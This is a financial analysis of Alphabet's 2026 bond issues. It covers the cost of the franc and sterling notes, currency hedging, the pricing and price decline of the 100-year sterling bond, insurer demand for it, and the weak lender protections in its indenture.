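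Alphabet's reported interest expense is a confusing guide to these costs. It jumped from $533 million in the first quarter to $1,278 million in the second, although coupons on all the notes can't have come to much more than $1 billion that quarter. Alphabet also recorded damages and accrued interest that quarter after losing a court case in Stockholm, which may explain part of the jump. But the expense leaves out $363 million of interest that Alphabet added to the cost of assets it was still building. With that included, operating income was about 25 times the quarter's interest, instead of 32 times.

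Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit. At Alphabet's overall 2025 tax rate of 16.8%, deducting the interest on the February notes would save it about $235 million a year in tax.

### A small spread on a high rate

Only about an eighth of the interest on the dollar notes pays lenders for the risk of lending to Alphabet. The average spread over Treasuries on the seven notes, weighted by size, was 62 basis points, or $123 million a year on $20 billion. The other $838 million or so is what the US government would have paid to borrow the same sums.

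Semafor's phrase "really cheap" fits the $123 million. Oracle's ten-year spread a week earlier was 82 basis points larger than Alphabet's. If Alphabet had paid that much extra on all its dollar notes, its annual interest would have been $164 million higher. But Disney paid a slightly smaller ten-year spread than Alphabet that week, so the terms were good but not exceptional.

The total interest rate looks less attractive. Alphabet still owes $9 billion on dollar notes it sold in 2020, some of which run until 2060, and none of them has a coupon above 2.25%. The 40-year note it sold in February has a coupon of 5.75%. Alphabet's business was strong in both years, and the difference is mostly due to the rise in government yields.

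Alphabet also paid a good deal more to borrow for longer. Its three-year dollar note yielded 3.83% and its 40-year note 5.79%. On the $7.25 billion of dollar notes due in 2046 or later, it pays about $134 million a year more than it would at the three-year rate. That is more than the spread costs it each year on the entire dollar sale. In exchange, the interest rate on that money is fixed for 20 to 40 years.

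### Why a 0.4% coupon can be expensive

Alphabet's three-year franc note has a coupon of 0.427%, compared with 3.7% on the three-year dollar note. Whether the franc note turns out cheaper depends on what francs cost in dollars when Alphabet repays it.

The ten-year notes show how much the franc would have to rise to cancel the saving. The franc note has a coupon of 1.2525% and the dollar note 4.8%. If the franc gains the same percentage against the dollar every year, the two loans cost the same when

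1.048 ÷ 1.012525 = 1.035

or a rise of 3.5% a year. Over ten years, that compounds to 41%. The dollar note pays interest twice a year, which raises the break-even slightly, to about 3.6% a year.

Alphabet borrowed CHF 575 million for ten years, worth about $743 million in February. The same amount of dollar debt would cost $35.7 million a year in interest, so borrowing in francs saves about $26 million in the first year. But if the franc rises by 3.5% a year, Alphabet will need $1,049 million to repay the loan in 2036, $306 million more than it received. If it sets aside each year's saving and earns 4.8% on it, it will have the extra $306 million.

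The franc can rise by 41%. The dollar lost 13% against the franc in 2025, according to Bloomberg, which means the franc gained about 15%, equal to four years of the break-even rise. The franc has since moved in Alphabet's favour. The franc notes were worth $3.77 billion at the end of June, about 4.5% less than at February's exchange rate.

Interest rates are lower in Switzerland than in the United States partly because Swiss prices tend to rise more slowly, which also tends to make a franc worth more dollars over time. Kamal Sharma, a currency strategist at Bank of America, called borrowing in low-rate countries "another form of carry". In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and invests in one with higher rates, hoping that exchange-rate changes won't wipe out the difference. The trade often makes money for years, then loses a lot when the borrowed currency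 suddenly rises.

The low coupons on the franc bonds also make the whole sale look cheaper than it was. If Alphabet had borrowed that money in dollars for the same terms, it would have paid about $178 million a year in interest on it instead of $42 million. The average interest rate on the whole sale would have been about 4.9% instead of 4.4%.

### What a currency swap does

Alphabet could have removed the exchange-rate risk with a currency swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments in different currencies at rates they agree on at the start. A swap of the ten-year franc note would work like this:

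| | Alphabet pays the bank | The bank pays Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | CHF 575 million | $743 million |
| Each year | interest in dollars | CHF 7.2 million |
| In 2036 | $743 million | CHF 575 million |

Alphabet would pass the bank's francs on to the bondholders and be left with a dollar loan. Even if the franc doubled against the dollar, Alphabet would be unaffected as long as the bank fulfilled the contract.

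The bank would charge Alphabet for the swap, because during it the bank holds francs, which earn little, while Alphabet holds dollars, which earn much more. The charge is roughly the difference. If it were lower, other companies could borrow francs, swap them into dollars, lend the dollars and make a nearly riskless profit. They would keep doing so until banks raised the price.

The six-year franc note gives a rough idea of how much of the saving would be left after a swap into dollars. Alphabet pays 0.89% on it. A six-year dollar note would have yielded about 4.34%, halfway between the yields on its five- and seven-year dollar notes, so the gap is about 3.45 percentage points. The Swiss government was borrowing to 2032 at 0.198% and the US government at about 3.86%, a gap of 3.66 points. So the entire saving came from lower Swiss interest rates. If a swap had cost the same as the gap between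 the two governments' yields, Alphabet would have paid about 4.55%, which is 21 basis points more than borrowing in dollars directly.

This estimate shows that almost none of the 3.45 points would remain after a swap, but it is too rough to show that the franc notes were a bad deal. Banks price swaps from the rates on short-term loans between financial institutions, and those rates can differ from government yields by more than 21 basis points.

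Small savings can remain if Swiss investors accept a lower spread than American ones, which they might do to diversify because they already own plenty of local borrowers' debt. That doesn't seem to have happened here, judging by the larger spreads on the franc and sterling notes. A bank may also offer good terms if it has other customers who want to swap dollars into francs.

Alphabet may also have paid more to borrow abroad to avoid selling too many bonds to dollar investors. Michael Brown of Pepperstone told Global Finance that Alphabet chose sterling partly to widen its pool of investors. If the sterling and franc notes cost 20 basis points more than dollar debt, Alphabet would pay about $23 million a year extra. Borrowing everything in dollars would still have cost more if the larger sale had raised the spread on all $31.5 billion by more than about 7 basis points. That seems quite possible,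 since the dollar sale would have been more than 50% larger.

### Whether Alphabet hedges its foreign debt

A company with income in pounds may not need a swap. If the pound rises, its sterling debt costs more in dollars, but its sterling income is worth more too. Alphabet took in $64 billion of revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first half of 2026, while interest on the sterling and franc notes is about $440 million a year.

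Alphabet's annual report says the company uses foreign-currency debt to reduce currency risk, along with swaps, options and forwards (contracts to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date). Alphabet can formally count this debt as a hedge of its foreign subsidiaries. When the dollar falls, the debt and the subsidiaries both rise in dollar value, and the two changes offset each other in shareholders' equity without affecting profit.

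Alphabet appears to have used only part of the new debt this way, based on its first accounts after the sale (Alphabet, 2026). The table's figures are in billions of dollars.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in foreign currencies | 15.6 | 26.4 | 45.9 |
| Foreign debt counted as a hedge of subsidiaries | 15.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Contracts to hedge currencies | 94.1 | 89.4 | 93.4 |

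At the end of 2025, nearly all of Alphabet's foreign debt counted as a hedge. The February sale added $11.1 billion of sterling and franc notes, but the hedge grew by only $4.2 billion. If the older euro notes still counted in full, Alphabet treated about two-fifths of the new notes as a hedge. The accounts don't show the split between pounds and francs.

Alphabet doesn't seem to have swapped the rest into dollars for the life of the notes. Its currency contracts fell by almost $5 billion in the quarter of the sale, whereas a full swap would have added about $11 billion. The totals don't rule out a full swap, because new swaps could have replaced contracts that expired. But the contracts Alphabet uses to protect its expected revenue last no more than 24 months, so they can't fix the cost of repaying a bond in 2036.

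Alphabet may cover some of the remaining debt with short-term forward contracts that it keeps renewing, or with cash it holds in the same currencies. Its profit for the first half of 2026 included a net currency loss of just $14 million, which suggests that something offset most of the swings. Covering the franc debt with short-term forwards would use up most of the saving on interest, because a forward to buy francs costs roughly the difference between dollar and franc interest rates.

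Alphabet has more reason to leave its sterling debt in sterling than its franc debt in francs. It lists the pound among its main currency exposures, along with the euro, the yen and the Australian and Canadian dollars, but not the franc. It would also be hard to find a bank willing to swap the 100-year sterling bond until 2126. If Alphabet has little income in francs, its unhedged franc notes are closer to Sharma's carry trade than to a hedge.

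### The value of fixing rates in February

Yields rose after the sale, so Alphabet benefited from borrowing early. Later in 2026, its 100-year bond fell below 90% of face value. At a price of 90, the bond yields about 6.8%, so a similar new £1 billion bond would have cost Alphabet about £68 million a year in interest. It pays £61 million on the existing bond, saving nearly £7 million a year for as long as the bond lasts.

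Alphabet's gain across all its debt was modest as of the end of June. At the end of 2025, the market value of its notes was about $3.5 billion below their face value, and most of that discount probably came from the notes it sold in 2020, which had very low coupons. The discount grew to $4.6 billion by the end of March and was $4.5 billion at the end of June. Alphabet doesn't record any of this as profit, because it doesn't adjust the notes in its accounts when market interest rates change.

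The gain is real only to the extent that Alphabet would otherwise have borrowed the money later at higher rates. It very likely would have, since it kept borrowing all year. But about 42% of the February money falls due by 2033, including $4.7 billion in 2029. Unless Alphabet can repay those notes from its own cash, it will have to refinance them at whatever rates lenders want then.

### Buying the debt back

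Alphabet could try to profit from the lower prices by buying back its own bonds. At a price of 90, it could cancel £100 million of the 100-year bond for £90 million. If it borrowed that £90 million for a century at the new yield of 6.8%, it would pay the same £6.1 million of interest a year as before. Its only gain would be owing £10 million less in 2126, which is worth about £14,000 today.

Using spare cash would make more sense, because buying the bond back at 90 would earn Alphabet 6.8% a year, compared with about 4.4% on its cash and securities. But Alphabet wants that cash for data centres, and a large purchase would push the bond's price up. The main benefit of fixing rates is that Alphabet keeps paying the old coupon.

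### If interest rates fall

The 100-year bond could still prove expensive. If Alphabet could borrow for 90 years at 4% in 2036, it would be paying about £21 million a year more in interest on this bond than on a new one of the same size. Repaying the bond early wouldn't help much, because the price of repaying it rises as yields fall.

Over 100 years, inflation matters as much as interest rates. If prices rise by 2% a year, the bond, which yields 6.142%, costs Alphabet about 4.1% a year after inflation, which is a lot for a borrower with its credit rating. At 4% inflation, the real cost would be about 2.1%.

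Overpaying by £21 million a year would make little difference to Alphabet, whose operations generated that much cash about every hour and a half in 2025. A fall in rates would matter more for the $7.25 billion of long dollar notes. If Alphabet could replace those at rates one percentage point lower, it would be overpaying by $72.5 million a year.

Actual currency swap quotes from 10 February would show whether the foreign notes were cheaper than dollar debt that day. If Alphabet left the notes unhedged, their final cost will depend on exchange rates when they fall due, starting in 2029. Fixing long rates looks like a good decision so far, but less than a year has passed, and the shortest of the long dollar notes has almost 20 years to run.

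## Why investors lent for 100 years, and how the bond's price has moved

By late July 2026, Alphabet's 100-year bond had lost almost a tenth of its February price. Most of the fall came from a rise in British government bond yields, and a 32-year version of the bond would have fallen nearly as far. A trader who had to sell in July lost money, but an insurer that bought the bond to pay pensions may have lost very little.

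### Matching promises with bonds

Life insurers and pension funds owe money for decades, and the amount they need today depends on interest rates. Suppose an insurer has promised to pay £10 million a year for 30 years. If it can earn 5% on its money, it needs

10 × (1 − 1/1.05³⁰) ÷ 0.05 = £153.7 million

If rates fall to 4%, an insurer needs £172.9 million to keep the same promise. If it held £153.7 million in cash, it would be £19.2 million short because of the fall in rates alone.

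Bonds protect against this because their prices rise when yields fall. The insurer wants bonds that gain about as much as its promises do, so it compares their durations (roughly the percentage change in value when yields move by one percentage point). The promises in this example have a duration of 11.4, and Alphabet's 100-year bond has one of about 16.2. The insurer could therefore put

153.7 × 11.4 ÷ 16.2 = £108 million

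into bonds like Alphabet's and keep the other £46 million in very short loans. A small change in rates would then move both sides by about the same number of pounds.

The bonds' payments would still not match the pensions' due dates. The bonds would pay about £6.6 million a year while the insurer owed £10 million, so it would have to sell some of them along the way at unknown prices. A more cautious insurer buys bonds whose interest and repayments arrive when the pensions fall due, so it doesn't need a 100-year bond to cover pensions that end in 30 years.

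Pension promises to younger people last longer, but the 100-year bond doesn't match those especially well either. A pension that starts in 30 years and lasts for 25 has a duration of about 39, more than twice the bond's. A gilt with a small coupon comes closer. The gilt due in 2073, the benchmark for Alphabet's bond, has a duration of about 26 even though it matures 53 years before the bond does. A fund that wanted only sensitivity to interest rates would have done better with the gilt.

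Alphabet's bond offers a long stream of income at a higher yield than the government pays. This is worth more to an insurer than to most other investors because of how British rules treat it.

### How the rules reward insurers

British life insurers follow rules called Solvency UK, which replaced the European rules that Marcus Ashworth mentioned in February. Insurers must hold capital against the risk that interest rates will move against them, and they need less capital if their bonds match the payments they have promised to policyholders.

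A larger reward comes from a rule called the matching adjustment. Insurers normally work out the value of their promises with a nearly riskless interest rate. If an insurer has the regulator's permission and holds bonds whose payments closely match the pensions it owes, it can use a higher rate:

matching adjustment = spread on the bonds − allowance for defaults and downgrades

Suppose the insurer's bonds have an average spread of 1.2 percentage points and the allowance is 0.5 points. The insurer can then value its promises at 5.7% instead of 5%, which lowers their value from £153.7 million to £142.2 million. It needs to set aside £11.5 million less on the day it buys the bonds.

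Gilts get little or no adjustment because they have little or no spread. The rule therefore gives insurers a strong reason to prefer company bonds, especially highly rated ones, for which the allowance is small. It treats the spread left after the allowance as dependable income, which is reasonable only if the insurer can keep the bond through any fall in its price.

About 95% of the bond's value at the time of sale came from interest due in the first 50 years. This makes it less of a problem for insurers that the bond's payments run far past the end of any pension they are paying now.

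Pension funds don't use the matching adjustment, but employers use the yields on high-quality company bonds to value the pension promises in their accounts. Tim Marklew of the consultancy LCP told Pensions Expert that schemes had been "guessing" what a 100-year bond of that quality would yield until Alphabet sold one. He thought the new bond had slightly raised the yields used, and so slightly lowered the reported value of the promises.

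### The supply of long gilts

The British government used to sell much more long-term debt. Reuters reported that it planned for gilts of more than 15 years, excluding those linked to inflation, to make up 13% of its sales in the financial year 2025-26, down from nearly 20% the year before and the lowest share since 1990.

The UK government then cut the share of long gilts in its planned bond sales again, to just over 9% of £252 billion in 2026-27, according to MNI's *Switch Auctions Offer UK DMO Options in FY26/27*. Planned sales of long gilts fell from about £39 billion to about £23 billion. The two longest notes in Alphabet's sterling sale totalled £2.25 billion, about a tenth of the government's planned long-gilt sales for the year.

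Long-dated debt was becoming scarce, which may explain why investors wanted Alphabet's bond. The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* gives demand from traditional pension funds, which it calls "extremely hungry for long-dated debt", as its first explanation for the orders.

But the government attributes the cut to weaker demand. Jessica Pulay, who runs the UK Debt Management Office (DMO), which sells gilts, told MNI that pension funds' demand for long gilts was in continuing structural decline. Stapleton gives the same reason in *Planned issuance of long-dated and index-linked gilts falls as DB demand drops*. At a meeting in January 2026, some of the dealers who buy gilts from the government and resell them also advised "continued caution" about the share of long gilts, according to the DMO's summary. If the government was selling fewer long gilts because fewer investors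 wanted them, the smaller supply doesn't prove that investors couldn't get enough of them.

Both accounts can be true if the demand has moved from pension funds to insurers. Most British pension schemes no longer admit new members, so the remaining term of the pensions they owe gets shorter every year. Many employers eventually pay an insurer to take over those pensions, in a deal called a buyout. The scheme may have held mostly gilts, but the insurer will want company bonds because of the matching adjustment. A buyout can therefore shift demand from long gilts to long company bonds.

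Rob Skelton of First Actuarial told Pensions Expert that higher company bond yields can make buyouts cheaper, because insurers use those yields to set their prices. He called the effect of Alphabet's sale on yields "marginal".

Insurers had few long company bonds to choose from. Companies sell about £50 billion of sterling bonds of all lengths a year, and Alphabet's five notes equalled more than a tenth of that. Lale Akoner, an analyst at the broker eToro, said in MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'* that demand for very long sterling bonds could help to hold down long gilt yields. She added that the economy and politics would probably matter more, and that part of her forecast proved more accurate.

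Investors will still buy large amounts of long-dated sterling debt if the yield is high enough. In September 2026 the UK government offered £4.25 billion of a gilt due in 2056 and received £87.2 billion of orders, according to Business Quarter's *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026). Orders were more than 20 times the amount for sale, twice the ratio for Alphabet's 100-year bond. The gilt yielded 5.8168%, the highest yield on any gilt the government had sold since comparable records began in 1998.

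### Who bought the bond

Banks don't publish lists of who receives the bonds they sell, so the public evidence on who bought the 100-year bond is mostly investors' comments about buyers in general.

Nuwan Goonetilleke of the insurer Phoenix and Greg Venizelos of the wealth manager St James's Place discussed the sale with City AM, but neither said his firm had bought any of the bond. The minimum purchase of £100,000 kept out most private investors, but it doesn't indicate whether the buyers were insurers or hedge funds.

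Some buyers probably bought the notes to keep up with a bond index, without a strong opinion about Alphabet or the next hundred years. Many funds either copy an index of sterling bonds or have managers whose results are compared with one. Alphabet's £5.5 billion of notes would quickly become a large part of such an index. A trader quoted in City AM's *Will Alphabet's century bond start a new trend?* said that funds therefore had to own some of the debt or be "underweight everything relative to everyone else". A fund is underweight in a bond when it holds less of it than the index does, which makes the manager look bad if the bond does well.

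This is a weak reason to lend, but it can produce steady holders, since an index fund doesn't sell a bond just because its price has fallen. The fund's investors bear the risk. Marklew warned that Alphabet could make up so much of the funds tracking bonds of 15 years or more that trouble at that one company would "distort" their results.

Venizelos called demand "solid rather than exceptional" because the bond wasn't trading at a notable premium after the sale. As with the dollar notes, the price suggests that many bidders had inflated their orders or had hoped for a quick profit.

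Insurers probably hold a good part of the bond, since the rules favour them and few other investors have as much use for it. This is an inference, because it is unknown how the bond was split among insurers, index funds and traders. The split affects how many holders might have to sell if the price falls.

### What a buyer paid for

The bond pays £6.125 a year on each £100 of face value and returns the £100 in 2126. At a yearly yield *y*, its price when sold was

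price = (6.125 ÷ *y*) × (1 − 1/(1 + *y*)¹⁰⁰) + 100/(1 + *y*)¹⁰⁰

The first part is the value of the hundred interest payments and the second is the value of the repayment. At the yield of 6.142% they come to

£99.47 + £0.26 = £99.73

The first 12 interest payments accounted for half of the bond's price. If Alphabet paid all the interest for a century and then failed to repay the principal, a buyer in 2026 would have overpaid by about 0.25%.

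The same arithmetic explains why the duration is so low for such a long bond. If a bond paid interest forever and never returned the face value, its price would be the coupon divided by the yield, and its duration would be

1 ÷ 0.06142 = 16.3

The 100-year bond behaves almost exactly like a bond that never matures. Its duration is 16.2, compared with about 14.2 for Alphabet's 32-year sterling notes, due in 2058. Extending the 100-year bond's maturity further would add practically nothing to its duration.

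Piers Ronan of Truist Securities was therefore right that the bond carries little more interest-rate risk than a 30-year one, but only because its coupon is high. At a yield of 2%, a bond that never matured would have a duration of 50, which is why the 100-year bonds that European borrowers sold when rates were very low fell so much further in price.

Duration is accurate only for small changes in yield. Larger ones require working out the whole price again at the new yield, which gives these results for the two longest sterling notes:

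| Change in yield | Change in price, 100-year bond | Change in price, 32-year notes |
|---|---|---|
| Up 2 points | −24.6% | −23.0% |
| Up 1 point | −14.0% | −12.7% |
| Down 1 point | +19.3% | +15.9% |
| Down 2 points | +47.4% | +36.0% |

On both bonds, the holder gains more from a fall in yields than they lose from an equal rise. This property, called convexity, arises because a bond's duration changes as its yield does. When yields rise, the present value of the distant payments shrinks to almost nothing, so further rises reduce it little. When yields fall, those payments become valuable again, and their value responds more strongly to each further fall.

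Investors often estimate the effect with the formula

change in price ≈ −*D* × change in yield + ½ × *C* × (change in yield)²

where *D* is the duration and *C* measures the convexity. For the 100-year bond *D* is 16.2 and *C* is about 521. If the yield rises by one point, or 0.01, the duration takes 16.2% from the price and the convexity gives back 2.6%, for a loss of about 13.6%. If the yield falls by one point, the two effects add up to a gain of 18.8%. Smaller terms that the formula leaves out account for the difference from the table.

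GlobalCapital blamed "extreme convexity" for the sharp losses it warned of in February, but those come from the duration. Convexity makes them smaller.

Some investors will accept a lower yield to get convexity. Suppose yields are equally likely to rise or fall by two percentage points. The average result is a gain of 11.4% on the 100-year bond and 6.5% on the 32-year notes, even though the average yield hasn't changed. Convexity is worth almost nothing if yields barely move, but an investor who expects large moves but doesn't know their direction has a reason to choose the longer bond.

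This helps to explain the low yield on the 2073 gilt. Buyers of Alphabet's 100-year bond got convexity without giving up any yield, but took on the risk of lending to one company after 2058. The convexity is also less dependable than a gilt's. Yields often fall because the economy is in trouble, and investors may then want a larger spread from a company, which would reduce the gain.

### From 99.7 to below 90

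Within weeks of the sale, in late February, the United States first struck Iran and investors began to expect more inflation, which lowers a bond's value by reducing what its fixed payments will buy. Long British debt fell more than most because the country relies on imported energy, according to Lyon (2026), in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*. Lyon also cites growing doubts about how much the large technology companies will earn from their spending, and puts the bond's loss at more than 7% by 22 July.

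The next day, the bond's price fell below 90 for the first time. Dealers were quoting 89.978, according to Eastmoney's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成 超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. That is 9.8% below the February price. Holders had also earned about £2.70 of interest on each £100 by then, which reduces their loss to about 7%. Lyon's figure fits the July price if it includes that interest. Otherwise the bond would have had to fall by more than two points in a day.

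At a price of 89.978, the bond yielded about 6.81%, compared with 6.142% at the sale. Based on duration alone, the loss would have been 10.8%, but because of convexity, holders lost about £1 less than that for every £100 they had invested.

Eastmoney adds that each further percentage-point rise in yield could cut the price by nearly 15p per £1 of face value. This looks like a percentage mistaken for pence. The bond's duration had fallen to about 15 by July, so a one-point rise would cut a price of 90p by about 15%, or 13.5p. After allowing for convexity, the loss would be about 12p.

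Gilt yields kept rising after July. The 30-year yield reached about 5.9% on 1 September, its highest since 1998, before closing at 5.85% (Xinhua, *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998*, 2026). It passed 6% on 1 October and touched 6.029% (Business Quarter, *UK borrowing costs hit three-decade high*, 2026). On 7 October it rose 13 basis points in a few hours and peaked at 6.036% (Milliken, *UK 30-year gilt yields hit 28-year high in global selloff*, 2026).

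Alphabet's 100-year bond yielded 6.05% when it was sold in February, measured the same way. Eight months later, an investor could get almost the same return by lending to the British government for 30 years.

The price from 23 July is the latest that the press reported widely, so the bond's value in October has to be estimated. The 30-year gilt yield had risen by about 75 basis points since the sale. If the gilt part of the bond's yield rose by the same amount, the price depends on the spread:

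| Spread on 7 October | Estimated yield, half-yearly basis | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| 120 basis points, as in February | 6.80% | about 88.6 |
| 140 basis points, as in July | 6.99% | about 86.1 |

Very long gilts don't always move in step with 30-year ones, so the true price may have been a point or two outside this range. It was almost certainly below the July price unless investors had become noticeably more willing to lend to Alphabet. The move on 7 October alone would have lowered the price by about £1.70 per £100 of face value, more than three months' interest on the bond.

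### How much of the fall was Alphabet's

The bond's price can fall because gilt yields rise or because investors want a larger spread from Alphabet. Eastmoney reports that the spread over a riskless benchmark reached a high of 139.8 basis points. If the benchmark was still the 2073 gilt, and the spread was at or near its high on 23 July, the loss divides as follows:

| | 10 February | 23 July | Change | Effect on price |
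|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilt yield | 4.85% | 5.30% | +45 basis points | about −£6.80 |
| Spread | 1.20% | 1.40% | +20 basis points | about −£2.95 |
| Bond's yield, half-yearly basis | 6.05% | 6.70% | +65 basis points | −£9.75 |

About 70% of the fall would then be due to gilts and 30% to Alphabet.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Eastmoney doesn't name the benchmark, but it is unlikely to have been a 30-year gilt. Subtracting 1.40 points from the bond's July yield gives 5.30%, almost the same as the 5.29% a 30-year gilt yielded in February, yet by every account gilt yields rose over those five months. The 2073 gilt, or something close to it, fits much better. If the spread had already fallen from its high by 23 July, Alphabet's share of the loss was smaller than 30%.

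Even the 20 basis points only partly reflected investors' judgment of Alphabet's own finances. Eastmoney links the fall partly to worries about how much AI debt was coming to market. Michael Teig, a credit strategist at the Italian bank UniCredit, wrote the same day that spreads had widened on hyperscalers' bonds generally, and that this had revived the debate about whether their business models could support such large capital spending.

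The part due to gilt yields is harder to divide by cause. War raised oil prices, which raised expected inflation and therefore yields, so the first two causes in most accounts are really one. Oil was above $100 a barrel on 7 October. British shop prices rose by 1.5% in the year to August, up from 0.9% in the year to July, as businesses passed on the higher cost of energy and materials.

Government borrowing, including Britain's, is a separate cause. The British government borrowed £56.7 billion between April and July, less than in the same months of 2025 but £2.3 billion more than its official forecaster had expected. The day before the October peak, economists at Bank of America predicted that the budget of John Healey, the new finance minister, would add £15 billion to borrowing in each of two years.

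Yields were rising in other countries too. American 30-year yields reached their highest since 2002 on 7 October, but rose by only 7 basis points that day, about half as much as British ones. Milliken notes that gilts normally move more than US government bonds on such days, so Britain's budget can't account for the whole difference.

Falling demand from pension funds may also have contributed, and Business Quarter lists it among the influences on long gilt yields. The 30-year yield rose to a 28-year high even though the government had cut its sales of long gilts by about two-fifths. A shortage of long sterling debt may have helped Alphabet sell its bond, but it did little to support the price afterwards.

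### Whether a matched holder has lost anything

Insurers and pension funds also owe future payments, and the rise in yields lowered the present value of those payments. Suppose a fund bought £100 million of the bond in February to cover payments worth £100 million with the same duration. By 23 July the bonds were worth about £90 million. If the fund uses gilt yields to value its payments, the rise of 45 basis points had reduced their value to about £93 million. The fund was about £3 million short, before counting interest, almost entirely because Alphabet's spread had widened.

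Under other rules the gap may be even smaller. An employer that values its pensions using the yields on highly rated company bonds will report a smaller liability when spreads widen across the market. An insurer with a matching adjustment can use a higher discount rate when the spread on its bonds grows, as long as the rating and the regulator's allowance stay the same. The value of its promises then falls by almost as much as the value of its bonds, so it reports hardly any loss.

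The fund could have waited until July and earned 6.81% instead of 6.142%. Not waiting would have been an expensive mistake for a trader, but the fund matches its bonds to the payments it has promised so that it doesn't have to guess where yields will go. Waiting would have left those payments unmatched for five months, and if yields had fallen by a point instead, the fund would have needed another £19 million to buy the same bonds.

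Inflation is a more serious problem for these holders. Many British pensions rise with prices, often up to a limit, while the bond's £6.125 payment never changes. If yields rise because investors expect more inflation, the bond loses value, but a fund with such pensions also expects to pay out more, so the value of what it owes falls only a little. Fear of inflation was one of the main causes of the rise in yields in 2026, so a scheme that used the bond to cover rising pensions may have been left with a good part of the £6.80 loss that came from gilts. Insurers that owe fixed pensions didn't have this problem.

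A holder who needs cash may also have to sell, which turns a paper loss into a real one. In the autumn of 2022, British pension funds that had used borrowed money to match their pension obligations had to sell gilts quickly as yields jumped, and their sales pushed prices down further. A £1 billion bond with few regular traders would be hard to sell at a good price in those conditions.

### What would show that the buyers were wrong

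Buyers wanted different things, so the price in July can't settle this for all of them. Investors who hoped to sell at a profit within months were wrong about 2026. They can still recover some of the loss by waiting for interest payments. After the first one, in February 2027, someone who paid 99.73 will break even at a price of about 93.6, a yield of around 6.5%.

Investors who bought for convexity need yields to fall a long way. If yields returned to February's level, these investors would only recover what they paid, while a yield two percentage points below that level would give them a gain of almost 50%. Less than a year has passed, which is too short to judge such a bet.

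For insurers, the bond's price matters less than Alphabet's rating. Even without a wider fall in gilts, a downgrade would increase the allowance for defaults, reduce the matching adjustment and raise the value of the pensions the insurer owes, just as its Alphabet bonds were losing value. If that happened while the pensions still had decades to run, the extra 16 basis points over the 32-year notes would look like too little compensation for the risk.

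The spread is a better guide for anyone who doesn't want to wait that long. If gilt yields went back to their February levels and investors still wanted 140 basis points from Alphabet, the bond would recover to only about 96.5. The shortfall of about £3 would be later investors' estimate of how much February's buyers had undercharged Alphabet. A gap of much more than 16 basis points between the 100-year bond and the 2058 notes would be more specific evidence that lenders had been wrong about the years after 2058.

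## What protects a lender for 100 years

The spread on Alphabet's 100-year bond pays lenders for the risk that the company declines. If it does, the contract gives them very few rights beyond the right to be paid on time.

According to Alphabet (2026), the dollar and sterling notes fall under an indenture dated February 2016. An indenture is the contract between a borrower and the trustee who represents its lenders. The loose terms therefore predate the AI boom, which weakens the argument that lenders were letting standards slip. However, Alphabet could have added promises for the new notes, and lenders could have insisted on them. Lenders who bought the notes due in 2126 got the same promises as those who bought the notes due in 2029.

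### Behind Google's creditors

Alphabet Inc. is a holding company whose subsidiaries, mainly Google, run most of the business. Only the parent owes the money on the notes, and Google hasn't guaranteed them. If the group failed, Google's own creditors would have the first claim on Google's assets, and the parent's lenders would share what was left.

Suppose the subsidiaries' assets sold for $500 billion in a bankruptcy, the subsidiaries owed $400 billion, and the parent owed bondholders $125 billion. The subsidiaries' creditors would be repaid in full. The bondholders would share the remaining $100 billion, or 80 cents on the dollar. If all creditors ranked equally, each would get about 95 cents on the dollar.

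In February this hardly mattered, because the subsidiaries had borrowed little. Alphabet reported in its preliminary prospectus for the sterling notes that at the end of 2025 they had about $2.5 billion of finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like loans) and no long-term borrowing. But it also warned that some leases that had not yet begun would be finance leases, and the total of all leases not yet begun had more than doubled by September. If Google signs the leases while Alphabet sells the bonds, each new data centre lease puts another creditor ahead of the bondholders.

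### If Alphabet is split up, bought or loaded with debt

The indenture sets no minimum for Alphabet's income or cash, and no maximum for its debt, dividends or share buybacks. Alphabet could pledge its assets to a new lender, who would then have first claim on them. The parent company had no secured debt of this kind at the end of 2025.

Alphabet could also split itself up without asking its bondholders. If it gave its shareholders separate shares in YouTube, for example, bondholders would keep their claim on the rest of Alphabet, which would have less income to repay them.

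If Alphabet merges or sells substantially all of its assets, the contract does require the company that takes over to be American and to take on the debt. But this rule doesn't cover sales for cash. Under the contract, Alphabet could sell everything for cash, pay the cash to shareholders and leave the bonds in an empty company. General law would probably prevent the most blatant version of this, because courts can reverse payments to shareholders that leave a company unable to pay its debts. But lenders would have to sue and win, which is slower and less certain than enforcing a specific promise.

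In a takeover, the buyer would have to honour Alphabet's bonds but would not have to repay them early. Many companies give lenders more protection through a change-of-control covenant, which typically lets lenders sell their bonds back at 101% of face value if a takeover pushes the rating below investment grade.

That right would be valuable to holders of the 100-year bond. In July, when the bond traded just under 90, it would have let them sell the bond back after a damaging takeover for about £11 above the market price per £100 of face value. The acquirer would have paid about £110 million over the market price on this bond alone, which is probably why a borrower would rather leave the covenant out.

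For now, nobody can take over Alphabet without its founders' agreement. Its Class B shares, most of which belong to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry ten votes each. In April 2025, Class B shares made up about 7% of all shares but carried almost 60% of the votes. Few buyers could afford the company, whose market value Advisor Perspectives put at almost $4 trillion in February. But the founders were born in 1973, so the bond will very likely outlast their control by decades.

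Lenders can act if Alphabet breaks a promise it did make. If it misses an interest payment, it has 30 days to catch up. After that, the trustee or the holders of a quarter of the bond (£250 million) can demand immediate repayment of the whole £1 billion. If Alphabet goes bankrupt, the debt comes due automatically. The indenture's general list of defaults doesn't include a missed payment on other Alphabet debt, so holders of this bond might have to wait while other lenders demand repayment.

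Alphabet needs the consent of every affected holder to delay a payment, cut the interest or the face value, or change the currency. It can change much of the rest of the contract if the holders of a majority of the debt agree. A hedge fund that bought 51% of the bond couldn't use its votes to cut an insurer's interest payments, although a bankruptcy court could still reduce them.

Under the contract, Alphabet will pay in dollars if banks and public institutions stop using the pound. It will use the exchange rate set by the US Federal Reserve or, if there is none, the latest one in *The Wall Street Journal*. That rate could be out of date if the newspaper has stopped publishing by then.

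### Whether lenders should have asked for more

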